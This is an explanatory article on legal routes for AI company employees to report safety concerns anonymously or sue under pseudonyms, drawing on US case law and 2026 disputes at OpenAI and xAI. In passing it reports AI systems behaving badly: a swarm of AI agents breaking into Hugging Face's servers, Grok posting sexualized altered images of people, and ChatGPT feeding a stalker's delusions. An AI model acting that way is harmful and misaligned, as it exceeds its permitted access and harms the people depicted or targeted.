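# Reporting AI safety concerns without being identified: what the law allows

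## What it means to report without being identified

Employees of AI companies sometimes learn of a safety failure before anyone outside does, and the law gives them several ways to report it, or sue over it, without making their names public. Some of these ways hide the name even from the official who reads the report, while others hide it only from the public and the employer knows who is complaining. Most of the law is American, because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, but the European Union has its own reporting channel.

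### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

The fear that makes such channels attractive became a public issue at the start of October 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of an incident in which a swarm of its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

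OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On October 9 it added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not say what the violations were.

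The three describe it differently. Korbak says that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep their models open to monitoring. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) quote him as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he "was speaking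 too much to third party safety organizations".

The two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, because a company can believe that an employee broke its information rules while the employee believes he was doing what the job required. This is particularly so if, as the three wrote of the Hugging Face investigation, "internal policies were being developed in real time". Without the specifics, an outsider cannot tell which account is more accurate.

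The three dealt with outsiders under their own names, as part of their work, and none describes making an anonymous report. The unidentified person in the story is the source of a September article in *The Information* about whether OpenAI could still monitor its newest model. The three deny being that source and say they do not know who was. They are more worried about the effect on the colleagues they left behind. If conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for sudden dismissal, they wrote, everyone at OpenAI is "left guessing where the line is". An employee in that position who finds a safety problem has good reason to ask first who will learn her name.

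### Four ways of keeping a name back

People use "anonymous" to describe several different arrangements. A report is strictly anonymous if its recipient does not know who made it, so they cannot leak the name or hand it over to a court. A confidential report includes a name, which the recipient must not pass on except as the law allows. Pseudonymous litigation is a lawsuit in which a party appears in the public record under a made-up name such as Jane Doe. The judge normally knows who Jane Doe is, and in most cases so does the company she is suing. A document under seal is filed with a court but stays closed to the public, and sometimes to the defendant, until a judge opens it.

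| Form | Does the public know the name? | Does the employer? | Does the agency? | Does the court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous report | No | No | No | No |
| Confidential report | No | No, unless a legal exception applies | Yes | Only if the matter reaches it |
| Pseudonymous lawsuit | No | Usually | Often no agency takes part | Usually |
| Filing under seal | Not while the seal lasts | Sometimes not while the seal lasts | Yes, if the government receives the filing | Yes |

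Take an invented case. Dana is an engineer at an AI company. After a big release she discovers that the system for detecting misuse was down for three weeks, although the company has told the public that it ran throughout. (The outage is not far-fetched. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, a nonprofit in Berlin that supports AI insiders, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* that at least one leading company had no working monitoring for three to four weeks after a major release.)

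If Dana sends this to a regulator through a web form that records nothing about her, she has made an anonymous report. The regulator cannot name her, but it also cannot ask her for the logs unless the form comes with some kind of mailbox, and it has little evidence of whether she is an engineer or a competitor. Her employer may still work out that she sent the report. If nine people knew about the outage, those nine are her anonymity set, the group of people who could have been the source. If the report includes a detail that only two of them saw, the set shrinks to two.

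If she signs the same report and the agency treats it as confidential, officials can question her properly, and the company learns at most that somebody is asking about its monitoring. Her safety then depends on how careful those officials are and on the exceptions in the law that requires them to keep her identity confidential.

Suppose next that the company guesses right and dismisses Dana. She can ask a court to let her sue as Jane Doe. If the court agrees, a future employer who searches for her name won't find the lawsuit, but the company has to know who she is to defend the dismissal. Or suppose the company had sold the model to a government department by citing its monitoring. A federal statute may then let Dana sue on the government's behalf, and the suit would begin under seal. The judge and the Justice Department would know her name, but the company might not know the suit exists.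 Once the judge lifts the seal, her name ordinarily becomes public.

### Preventing retaliation and paying for it afterwards

Anonymity protects an employee before any harm occurs, because a manager cannot dismiss, demote or exclude someone he cannot identify. Anti-retaliation law compensates the employee afterwards. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the usual remedy, in which the employee sues or complains to an agency and gets money or her old job back if she wins. The threat of having to pay may deter some employers, but it does not stop one who is determined to retaliate.

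A retaliation claim requires proof. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. They argue that, whatever happened in that case, almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the colleagues who stay infer that objecting could get them dismissed too.

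Anonymity can weaken an employee's protection against retaliation. An employee who sues for retaliation generally has to show that her employer knew, or at least suspected, that she had made a report. This is harder to show if she hid her identity well, and a company that correctly guessed she made the report can claim it never knew.

How much anti-retaliation law protects American workers depends on where they work and in what industry. The United States has no general federal whistleblower statute for private employees. Instead, Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, including one for railroad workers, another for people who make, pack and transport food, and a ban on punishing employees who complain to the federal workplace safety agency. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but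 only government employees can use it. State laws fill part of the gap. The most important for AI is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, whether to the government or inside the company.

Much of what worries AI safety staff breaks no law. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests show that the model, with a little manipulation, is very effective at helping someone make a bioweapon. Unless the release violated a law or regulation, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who warns the government. Illinois, by contrast, protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as another state that protects reports about more than violations of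 law, and California's newer AI statute, SB 53, covers some catastrophic risks. Where no statute applies, courts in many states still forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, though an employee can hardly predict how a judge will see her case. In *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) described AI staff as relying on "patchy state laws" or trying to fit their concerns into securities law.

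### Why AI insiders want anonymity

Much of the present debate goes back to contracts that OpenAI gave departing employees. In May 2024, news broke that the company was pressuring them to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose equity that had already vested (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Those who signed could never criticize the company, even on the basis of publicly known facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms, which later became the subject of a complaint to the federal securities regulator.

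LawAI points out that the apology did not change contract law. In most places, an AI company can still ask its staff to sign terms broad enough to deter most whistleblowing. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but employees cannot count on that, and few people would risk their savings on it. Anonymity helps because a company can withhold equity only from someone it can identify.

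In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Six withheld their names, according to Techyes' *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*, a copy of a report in *The Verge*. The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law helped little because it deals with illegal activity. Their requests included a "verifiably anonymous process" (quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*) for raising risks with a company's board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.

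OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The two positions differ mostly because the signatories wanted a "verifiably" anonymous process, meaning one whose anonymity they could check. Staff who call a hotline their employer provides have to trust that nobody is logging the call.

AIWI has since tried to find out how common these worries are, by surveying staff at the leading labs. It passed a separate link for each company through its own network, and later also put out a public call. Koch gave early results in the interview, while answers were still coming in:

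- About half the respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge how serious a risk was.
- Some 55% worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know that it existed or where to find it.
- More than 90% could not name a single organization that supports whistleblowers.
- Nobody was confident that the government would understand a concern and act on it, a result that Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, also cite.

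The written comments deal more directly with being identified. One respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which is the sort of harm that is hardest to take to court. Another found it uncomfortable even to ask what the procedures were. AIWI also reports a former insider's claim that managers were automatically notified when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, an employee at that company could draw attention to herself by taking the training, before she had anything to report.

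The percentages call for some caution. AIWI doesn't give a sample size, and 100% isn't hard to reach if only a couple of dozen people answered. Respondents also volunteered, many of them through the network of an organization that helps whistleblowers, so worried people are probably overrepresented. Anyone running an anonymous survey also has trouble verifying who is answering, much as a regulator with an anonymous tip line does. In the call for responses on its website, AIWI promises to collect no metadata, yet it lists metadata on how people complete the survey among its checks against impostors, along with trivia questions that only lab staff should be able to answer.

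A small collection of cases from AIWI covers six people who spoke under their own names and sixteen anonymous cases. AIWI says that anonymous reporting has far outpaced public disclosure over the past year, and it found insiders raising concerns anonymously through journalists. Many of those reports were probably confidential rather than strictly anonymous, since a journalist usually knows who the source is.

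### What employers can fairly object to

A company with nothing to cover up can still dislike anonymous reporting, because much of what an AI developer owns is information that an employee could take, such as its training methods and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). LawAI observes that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring someone with access to them. Such a law might also endanger the public, because a detailed account of a dangerous capability can help others reproduce it.

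Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given civil and criminal immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosing the secret to a newspaper. It also does not cover disclosing one to warn about a danger that breaks no law, so the tester in LawAI's bioweapon example would have to leave trade secrets out of the warning.

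Leaks also raise a security concern, because the company has to find out how the material got out, and until it does, it can't easily tell a conscientious employee from a thief. Insiders can get advice without creating this problem. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets them ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential information or saying where they work. They reach it through Tor, a network that conceals where a message comes from.

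Anonymity also affects the person accused. A manager facing an unnamed source cannot ask what the source saw or whether the source bears a grudge, and will find it hard to correct an honest mistake. One insider who responded to AIWI's survey mentioned the risk of "escalating minor issues into major crises". Korbak and colleagues, writing as the people accused, made a similar complaint. They said rumors were going around OpenAI about their part in sharing a board-level memo, but they had no chance to respond because nobody had ever raised the matter with them.

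## Suing as Jane Doe in federal court: the garment workers' case and the xAI ruling

A person who sues in an American federal court must normally use her own name. Rule 10(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the title of a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, to name all the parties. Rule 17(a) requires the person whose rights are at stake to be the one who brings the case. Court papers normally identify children by initials, but no federal rule sets out when an adult may sue as Jane Doe.

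Judges have made the exceptions themselves. A plaintiff files her complaint as Jane Doe and asks the judge for permission to keep using the pseudonym. The defendant can object. The judge then weighs the plaintiff's need for secrecy against the harm to the defendant and the public's interest in open courts. *The Law of Pseudonymous Litigation* (2022), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, surveys the decisions and finds courts sharply split in nearly every category of case.

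Courts prefer real names because the public pays for the courts and should be able to see how judges use their power. Reporters have also broken major stories using civil court records. But openness now harms the people involved more than it used to. Volokh notes that newspapers rarely covered ordinary employment suits, while searching for a person's name today often brings up the cases she took part in. He mentions employees who lost their jobs over alleged misconduct and believe the accusation was a pretext. Suing to clear their names may spread the accusation further.

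### The garment workers of Saipan

A federal suit against an AI company in San Francisco would fall under the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and eight other western states. Judge Harry Pregerson set out the court's test for suing under a pseudonym in *Does v. Advanced Textile Corp.* (2000), a case about clothing factories on Saipan, an American island in the western Pacific.

Twenty-three workers, 21 from China and two from Bangladesh, had sued 21 manufacturers over unpaid overtime and excessive charges for food and unsanitary housing. They sued on behalf of about 25,000 garment workers, any of whom could join. Workers like them typically paid several thousand dollars to get the job, and still owed the money if they lost it. Before the workers left China, recruiters told them not to complain. The recruiters demanded fines from the families of some who did. Factory managers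 asked workers whether they had talked to lawyers and threatened them with dismissal, blacklisting and deportation.

The employers produced statements from workers who had complained without retaliation, and pointed to plaintiffs in other wage cases on the island who had given their names. The trial judge refused to let the workers sue under pseudonyms. He thought the retaliation they feared was speculative and largely economic, and he noted that federal wage law already forbids punishing employees who complain.

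The Ninth Circuit reversed him. When a plaintiff wants a pseudonym to avoid retaliation, it held, the judge must weigh five things:

- how severe the threatened harm is
- how reasonable the plaintiff's fear is
- how vulnerable she is to that retaliation
- how much the pseudonym would prejudice the other side at each stage of the case
- whether the public interest is better served if she gives her name

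The trial judge had assumed that economic harm could never be severe enough. Pregerson rejected that assumption, but he wrote that dismissal and blacklisting are perhaps the typical ways employers retaliate, and that a plaintiff has to face something worse than the typical plaintiff does. The garment workers met that test because the authorities could deport them if they lost their jobs, and they knew of people in China who had faced threats of arrest over unpaid recruitment debts.

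To show that their fear was reasonable, the workers had to show that they had received threats and that a reasonable person would believe them. They did not have to prove that anyone intended to carry out the threats. The legal ban on retaliation, which the trial judge had cited, did not make their fear unreasonable. An American judge could do nothing for the workers once they were back in China, and hiding an employee's name protects her better than a right to sue afterwards. Even the Secretary of Labor maintained that the ban did not work.

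The workers were also unusually vulnerable. Their contracts stopped them from moving to another factory, and they lived in company housing. They were 23 of 25,000 workers, and the court expected each of them to become safer as more joined the suit. By the time of the hearing, 320 had filed papers to join.

The manufacturers said they could not defend themselves without knowing who was accusing them. Pregerson answered that they did not need the names yet, since discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, was on hold. The manufacturers had already identified as many as ten of the workers, which he thought weakened their objection, and that left thirteen people to protect. He also did not see how withholding the names would make the issues harder for the public to understand, and he thought the public would lose more if frightened workers gave up the case.

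The workers could therefore hide their names even from their employers, at least until the trial judge decided whether to notify the other workers and those workers had a chance to join. The court also allowed plaintiffs to appeal immediately when a judge refuses a pseudonym, because an appeal at the end of the case, after their names were public, would be useless.

### Threats that did not suffice

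Ten years later, in *Doe v. Kamehameha Schools* (2010), the same court upheld a refusal to let plaintiffs sue anonymously, even though they were children and had evidence of threats. The four children had sued Kamehameha Schools, a private system in Hawaii that admits applicants with Native Hawaiian ancestry ahead of everyone else. Judge Robert Beezer described why they were afraid. After a court ordered the schools to admit a boy without Hawaiian ancestry in an earlier case, people called for violence against white children, and the chief federal prosecutor in Hawaii publicly warned that racial threats were a crime. Online commenters wrote that the four children "will need 10 bodyguards lol". A caller told their lawyer that he and his clients would now get the beating they deserved.

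The children wanted protection from strangers. The schools' lawyers and some staff already had the children's names, and a court order barred them from passing the names on.

A plaintiff must show both that the harm she fears is severe and that her fear is reasonable. The Ninth Circuit agreed that a beating is severe harm, but the children lost because they had not shown that their fear was reasonable. The lower court judges had found that the threats from earlier disputes were not aimed at these children, that people write things online that they would never act on, and that the children had picked a few comments out of hundreds. Two students without Hawaiian ancestry had attended the schools with no reported incidents, and one of them had sued under his own name.

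This is hard to reconcile with the garment workers' case, where the court did not require each worker to show an individual threat, because the evidence suggested that all the foreign workers had reason to be afraid. The most likely explanation is who made the threats. The managers and recruiters on Saipan had power over the workers and had used it against others, while nobody knew who the commenters in Hawaii were or whether they meant their threats.

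The outcome also reflected the limits of an appeal, since an appeals court overturns such a decision only if the trial judge abused his discretion. Beezer called the analysis "quite difficult" and wrote that his court might have allowed pseudonyms if it had been free to weigh the factors afresh. It would probably also have upheld a ruling in the children's favor. Whether a Jane Doe can stay anonymous therefore depends a good deal on which trial judge she gets. When the Ninth Circuit (2010) declined to rehear the case, Judge Stephen Reinhardt and the chief judge dissented, objecting that the court was making children risk their physical and mental well-being to bring a civil rights suit.

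The Ninth Circuit was no more willing to allow anonymity in *Doe v. Ventura Unified School District* (2026), an unpublished decision that does not bind later courts. A mother challenging California's school vaccination law on religious grounds described what "could" or "probably would" happen if her name came out. Two of the three judges held that bare assertions do not make a fear reasonable and that social stigma is not severe harm. Judge Bumatay dissented because he thought the trial judge should have considered the danger to her son, whose disabilities the case could expose. He also saw no harm to the defendants, since all but one knew who she was and she had offered to tell the remaining one.

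### Grok's deepfakes and the objections of xAI

In July 2026, a federal trial judge in San José applied the garment workers' test in a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Four people were suing over sexualized images of them made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, three of them say they posted photos of themselves on the social network X in the first days of January and soon found that Grok had publicly posted altered versions. The fourth, called South Carolina Roe in the court papers, says her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor.

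xAI opposed pseudonyms for all four and filed a separate motion to make Roe use her real name. The companies behind Grok argued that this would serve the federal rules and the public interest and would raise no privacy concerns, according to Mealey's *Entities Behind Grok AI Contest Need For Pseudonymity In Deepfake Suit* (2026). On July 30 Judge P. Casey Pitts rejected both requests. As Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, he found the plaintiffs' fears of harm and retaliation reasonable.

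According to internetcases' summary of the ruling, *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous*, the judge considered the threatened harm severe because the images could cause emotional distress and damage the plaintiffs' reputations and employment. He found their fear reasonable because people who publicly criticized Grok's deepfakes had commonly been targeted by harassment campaigns. He also considered the plaintiffs especially vulnerable because anyone who learned their names could use Grok to make more such images.

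xAI had argued that pseudonyms would complicate its interviews with witnesses and raise its costs. The judge replied that it could still identify the plaintiffs in discovery and at trial, since the pseudonyms applied only to public filings, and that it had not shown that its costs would rise much. If a jury might be biased by the pseudonyms, he could give it instructions or require the plaintiffs to use their full names at trial. A plaintiff who wins a pseudonym at the start may therefore lose it if she does not settle.

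xAI also denied that the plaintiffs had a compelling privacy interest. Here the judge relied on a separate ground that the Ninth Circuit recognizes, the protection of sensitive and highly personal matters. If the names came out, strangers could look for the very images the case is about.

An AI whistleblower could use only part of this reasoning. She could collect evidence of what happened to others who criticized the same company, as the plaintiffs did with Grok's critics, which is stronger than a guess about what strangers might do. But a complaint about a broken monitoring system reveals nothing intimate about her, so she would have to justify her anonymity by the risk of retaliation alone.

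### How other circuits word the test

The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, lists six factors in favor of a pseudonym and three against. They include how far the plaintiff has kept her identity confidential, whether she would drop the case if she had to give her name, and whether either side has an illegitimate motive. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, set out ten factors in *Sealed Plaintiff v. Sealed Defendant* in 2008. Like the Ninth Circuit, it considers the plaintiff's vulnerability and how the prejudice to the defendant changes as the case proceeds. It also considers whether the defendant is a government body or a private party, and whether some other measure would protect the plaintiff's confidentiality.

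These differences could help or hurt a whistleblower. She may be too afraid of exposure to sue under her own name, which the Third Circuit counts in her favor. If she has already given a newspaper interview under her own name, both eastern courts will count that against her.

Matthew Brann, a trial judge in Pennsylvania whom Volokh quotes, called the Third Circuit's list of factors "hopelessly imprecise and redundant" and reduced it to two questions: whether the plaintiff would risk severe harm by suing under her real name, and whether a particularly strong public interest in knowing her name outweighs that risk. Volokh suspects that some of the variation between cases comes from judges' sympathy for certain kinds of litigants, such as fellow lawyers and promising college students.

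### Fear for a career

Most AI employees who want to stay unnamed are afraid for their careers, and courts seldom accept this as a reason. In 1979, for example, the Fifth Circuit refused to let four lawyers join a sex discrimination suit against two law firms without giving their names. It reasoned that they faced no greater threat of retaliation than the typical plaintiff in such a case, and that other women had sued big law firms openly. In a passage quoted in *One-Sided Pseudonymity* (Volokh, 2025), the court added that "basic fairness" required the lawyers to use their real names because the firms stood publicly accused of breaking federal law.

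Later courts have mostly, but not always, followed this line. In 2020 a New York judge let a defendant use a pseudonym because the defendant was a partner at a well-known law firm and also taught law. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, objects to such exceptions because almost any lawsuit can hurt someone's reputation, so pseudonyms would become the norm if that were enough.

On August 27, 2026, the federal trial court in Washington, which uses a similar five-factor test, refused to let a man sue the US Secret Service anonymously. He said the agency had rejected him for a job because of unlawful discrimination. *Court denies job seeker's bid to sue Secret Service anonymously* (Santiago, 2026) reports that he expected the agency to deny him contracting work if it learned of the suit. His case exposed nothing intimate, and his fear was about money. He had also sued similar defendants under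 his own name before, so hiding his name in this case would not have protected him much. The court counted in his favor that he was suing the government and that he had offered to give the agency his name under seal. But if the agency was going to learn his name anyway, a pseudonym could not have stopped it from blacklisting him.

Government employees have done better when they could show a danger beyond lost work. Bloomberg Law's *USAID Workers Cite Fear of Musk to Stay Anonymous in DOGE Suit* (2025) describes aid workers who told a Maryland judge that they feared being "trolled, fired or worse", and who kept their names secret. In *Federal Bureau of Investigation Agents Association v. U.S. Department of Justice*, current FBI employees asked for pseudonyms because they expected the government to expose them to vigilantes for their work on the January 6 investigations. The same Washington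 court has since cited that case to support the view that a risk such as doxing, the hostile publication of someone's personal details, can justify a pseudonym. In March 2026 it also let two former agents use pseudonyms to challenge their firing, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ex-FBI-Agents Alleging They Were Fired for Working on "Arctic Frost" Can Proceed* (2026). They said the FBI had dismissed them for working on an investigation into the 2020 election.

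### Is it fair to name only the defendant?

When an anonymous plaintiff sues a named defendant, only the plaintiff's reputation is protected. Volokh argues that this is often unfair, especially when the plaintiff alleges sexual assault, because the accusation stigmatizes the defendant at least as much as the plaintiff. Fear of publicity may also keep some defendants from raising good defenses, just as it may keep some plaintiffs from bringing good claims.

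He also has practical objections. People may exaggerate more easily when they are not named. In a suit by Boeing 737 MAX pilots, a federal judge wrote, "Anonymity makes people feel less restrained in what they say." Witnesses who know something about the plaintiff's honesty cannot come forward if they do not know who the plaintiff is. Jurors who see that the judge is hiding the plaintiff's name may infer that the defendant is dangerous.

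A pseudonym also affects settlements. A lawsuit brings both sides legal fees, stress and harm to their reputations, which gives each a reason to settle. A pseudonym reduces that burden for the plaintiff but not for the defendant. She can hold out for longer, so *Doe v. Smith* will tend to settle for more than *Jones v. Smith*, other things being equal. Volokh therefore proposes that a plaintiff who wants a pseudonym in such a case should file as *Doe v. Roe*, giving the defendant one too, and let the judge decide whether both, one or neither may keep it.

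Other judges see no unfairness as long as the defendant knows who is suing. A Maryland court reasoned in 2024 that the accusation does the same damage to the defendant whether the plaintiff signs it with her own name or as Jane Doe. Another argument, from the garment workers' case, is that an employee who enforces her rights also benefits the public, and that if she drops a good claim out of fear, nobody finds out whether the employer broke the law.

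The case for letting only the plaintiff use a pseudonym is stronger when the defendant is an AI company. Volokh concedes that this harms an institution less than an individual. His point about settlements still applies, but a company can also use a plaintiff's fear of publicity to settle for less than her claim is worth. Hiding both names is a poor remedy here, because a suit over a safety failure at an unnamed AI company would tell the public very little. If the employee also sues her manager personally, he has a much better claim to equal treatment than the company does.

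### Why the employer usually learns the name

In almost every pseudonymous case, the defendant knows who the plaintiff is. In a 1995 case involving Microsoft, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said it knew of no plaintiff who had been allowed to stay anonymous to the defendant, and that such a case would raise serious questions of due process. But a judge can allow only the defendant's lawyers and a few of its staff to learn the name, as happened in the Kamehameha case.

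A woman sued OpenAI as Jane Doe, saying ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a former boyfriend who stalked her. In *Why the Pseudonymity in Doe v. OpenAI?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh doubted that she qualified for a pseudonym. He argued that a pseudonym can protect a plaintiff only from people who do not already know who she is, and the man she feared knew her well. Her lawyers said they expected to need it only until his arrest. By Volokh's reasoning, an employee who fears her former boss would need to show a danger from somebody else, such as online harassers or other employers, to get a pseudonym.

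Courts have occasionally kept plaintiffs' names from the defendant as well. They did so in the garment workers' case and in two 2025 cases in Washington, D.C. In *Jane Does 1–2 v. Office of Personnel Management*, two federal employees brought a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of a large group, over emails that the government's personnel office had sent to the whole civilian workforce. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let five people challenge a government database of citizens' records without telling the government who they were. Four were naturalized citizens who feared that the government would try to take away their citizenship.

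Chief Judge James Boasberg called this a "rare step". It was possible because the plaintiffs wanted the same thing for everyone in the database, so the government could defend the program without knowing anything about these five. They had to give the court their real names in a sealed statement, and the government could ask for more information later if necessary.

A dismissed employee is in a different position from the garment workers, because her case is about what the company did to her. Current employees of an AI company might come closer if they challenged something that affected them all, such as a nondisclosure clause in their contracts. They would still have to show a threat worse than ordinary retaliation, and they would be suing a private company, whose reputation the suit could damage.

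Even the public may be able to work out a plaintiff's name from the details of a case, because a complaint describes events that people who were there will recognize. Plaintiffs then ask for more secrecy, which Volokh calls "pseudonymity creep". In the xAI case, they asked the judge to close the courtroom during any argument that would reveal who they were. But a plaintiff does not necessarily lose her pseudonym if someone guesses her name. In November 2026, in a ruling excerpted by Reason, the Fifth Circuit held that a woman had not lost her claim to a pseudonym just because internet sleuths might match her court papers to her public profile.

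### A dismissed safety engineer

Suppose Dana, the hypothetical engineer who found a three-week outage in her company's misuse monitoring, reported it and lost her job. The company says she mishandled confidential data. She has since moved to Oregon, so she can bring a state-law claim against her California employer in federal court if more than $75,000 is at stake. She files in San Francisco as Jane Doe.

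Her main fear is that no other AI company will hire her. That would be a severe harm, but under the garment workers' case, blacklisting alone counts as typical retaliation. Her request for anonymity would be stronger with evidence of threats of violence. If she were a foreign citizen who needed a new employer's sponsorship to stay in the country, blacklisting might force her to leave. That is closer to what the garment workers faced, although, unlike them, she would not be threatened with prison.

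She also has to show that her fear is reasonable. If she tells the judge only that the industry is small and people talk, she will probably fail, as the mother in the vaccination case did. A message from her manager promising to warn other companies about her would help much more, as would proof that strangers had harassed other critics of the company. The company can reply that several AI insiders have spoken out under their own names. The court in the garment workers' case gave little weight to other people's willingness to be named, but the court in the Kamehameha case counted an earlier student's openness against the children.

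A judge is unlikely to see a well-paid engineer as especially vulnerable, because the engineer can look for work in other industries and does not live in company housing. Her best counterargument is that only a few companies do her kind of work.

She is in a strong position on prejudice, since the company has her personnel file and can question her like any other plaintiff. The public interest factor is harder to predict. People can judge whether the monitoring failed without knowing her name, and they may never hear about it if she drops the case. But the company accuses her of misconduct, so her honesty matters, and some judges will want her to make her claims openly.

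Without a specific threat, she would probably lose the motion. She could then appeal at once, but the appeals court would defer to the trial judge. Otherwise she would have to refile under her own name or give up. The Secret Service applicant had 14 days to decide.

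## Suing under a pseudonym in California state court: Roe v. Smith

Many AI employees who sue over retaliation will have to file in a California state court. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and the main statute protecting their staff, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is a state law. Federal courts can hear state-law claims only in limited circumstances, mainly when the two sides come from different states or the suit also raises a federal claim. If Dana, the hypothetical engineer, had stayed in California instead of moving to Oregon, she would probably have to sue in state court.

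Devin Kim, an early hire at xAI, sued under his own name in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he accuses the company and its parent, SpaceX, of retaliation and wrongful discharge. He says his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. Kim risked less than most employees would, because the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had announced the week before that he was its new president. An employee who still hopes to work at a lab has more reason to want a pseudonym, but California judges can allow one only in rare cases.

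### Two former students and a press-freedom group

The leading decision, the California Court of Appeal's *Roe v. Smith* (2025), concerns defamation rather than employment. A young couple sued a former schoolmate and her mother for more than $5 million. The schoolmate had told other students that the boyfriend sexually assaulted both her and his girlfriend. The school ordered him to stay away, investigated, and found him not responsible. By then the couple had received dozens of harassing and violent comments on social media.

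The plaintiffs filed as Jane Roe and John Doe without asking the judge, and gave the defendants pseudonyms too. The First Amendment Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for press freedom and open government, was not a party to the case, but it asked the judge, through its lawyer, Volokh, to unseal the plaintiffs' names. The judge called the request premature because the plaintiffs had never obtained permission to hide their names, and told them to apply for it. They applied without submitting any sworn statements or exhibits. The defendants asked to keep their pseudonyms as well, also without evidence, and the judge granted both requests. He thought the public's interest in the names was "likely nominal at best" and that the couple had good reason to fear future employers would discover the allegations.

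The Coalition appealed the order allowing the plaintiffs to use pseudonyms, and the Court of Appeal reversed it in November 2025. Justice Richardson agreed that accusations of sexual misconduct between minors are highly sensitive. But the couple also had to show that their privacy outweighed the public's right of access, and they had no evidence that being identified would cause serious harm. The chance that an employer might find the lawsuit through an internet search, he wrote, "is not the equivalent of a fear of violence to one's family members", nor of deportation or arrest. Almost anyone suing over a damaging accusation could make the same argument, so accepting it would make pseudonyms the rule rather than a rare exception.

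The couple also said that publicity would expose them to retaliation by the defendants. The court answered that the defendants already knew who they were.

Part of the court's reasoning applies only to defamation. The couple had sued to clear their names, and the court did not see how they could do that while hiding them. This objection matters less to someone suing over a dismissal, who mainly wants compensation or her job back, unless she also sues for defamation because the company publicly accused her of misconduct. The court's discussion of future employers, however, could apply to almost any lawsuit.

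Anthony Oncidi, who represents employers at the law firm Proskauer, therefore expects people who sue employers, supervisors and coworkers to face "a steep burden". He overstates the ruling when he says the court refused to endorse a system that always names defendants and lets plaintiffs hide. The defendants in this case also had pseudonyms, and the court expressed no view on those because nobody had appealed that part of the order.

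### What the judge has to find

California's test grew out of a dispute over a closed courtroom. A judge trying a case between two Hollywood celebrities had shut out the public and the press whenever the jury was absent, to keep jurors from learning through the news what they were not supposed to hear. In 1999 the California Supreme Court held that the public has a constitutional right to attend civil trials and set strict conditions for closing one. The Court of Appeal extended those conditions to pseudonyms in 2022, in a case against Cisco, and *Roe v. Smith* followed it. For a dismissed employee, the procedure runs as follows:

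1. She files her complaint provisionally as Jane Doe and asks the judge for permission to continue that way. She should also give her real name under seal, so that the judge can check for a conflict of interest.
2. The judge holds a hearing and considers the evidence.
3. The judge must find an overriding interest, meaning one strong enough to overcome the public's right of access. Safety from violence can qualify.
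4. The judge must find a substantial probability that this interest will suffer if she uses her real name.
5. The pseudonym must be narrowly tailored, so that it hides no more than the interest requires.
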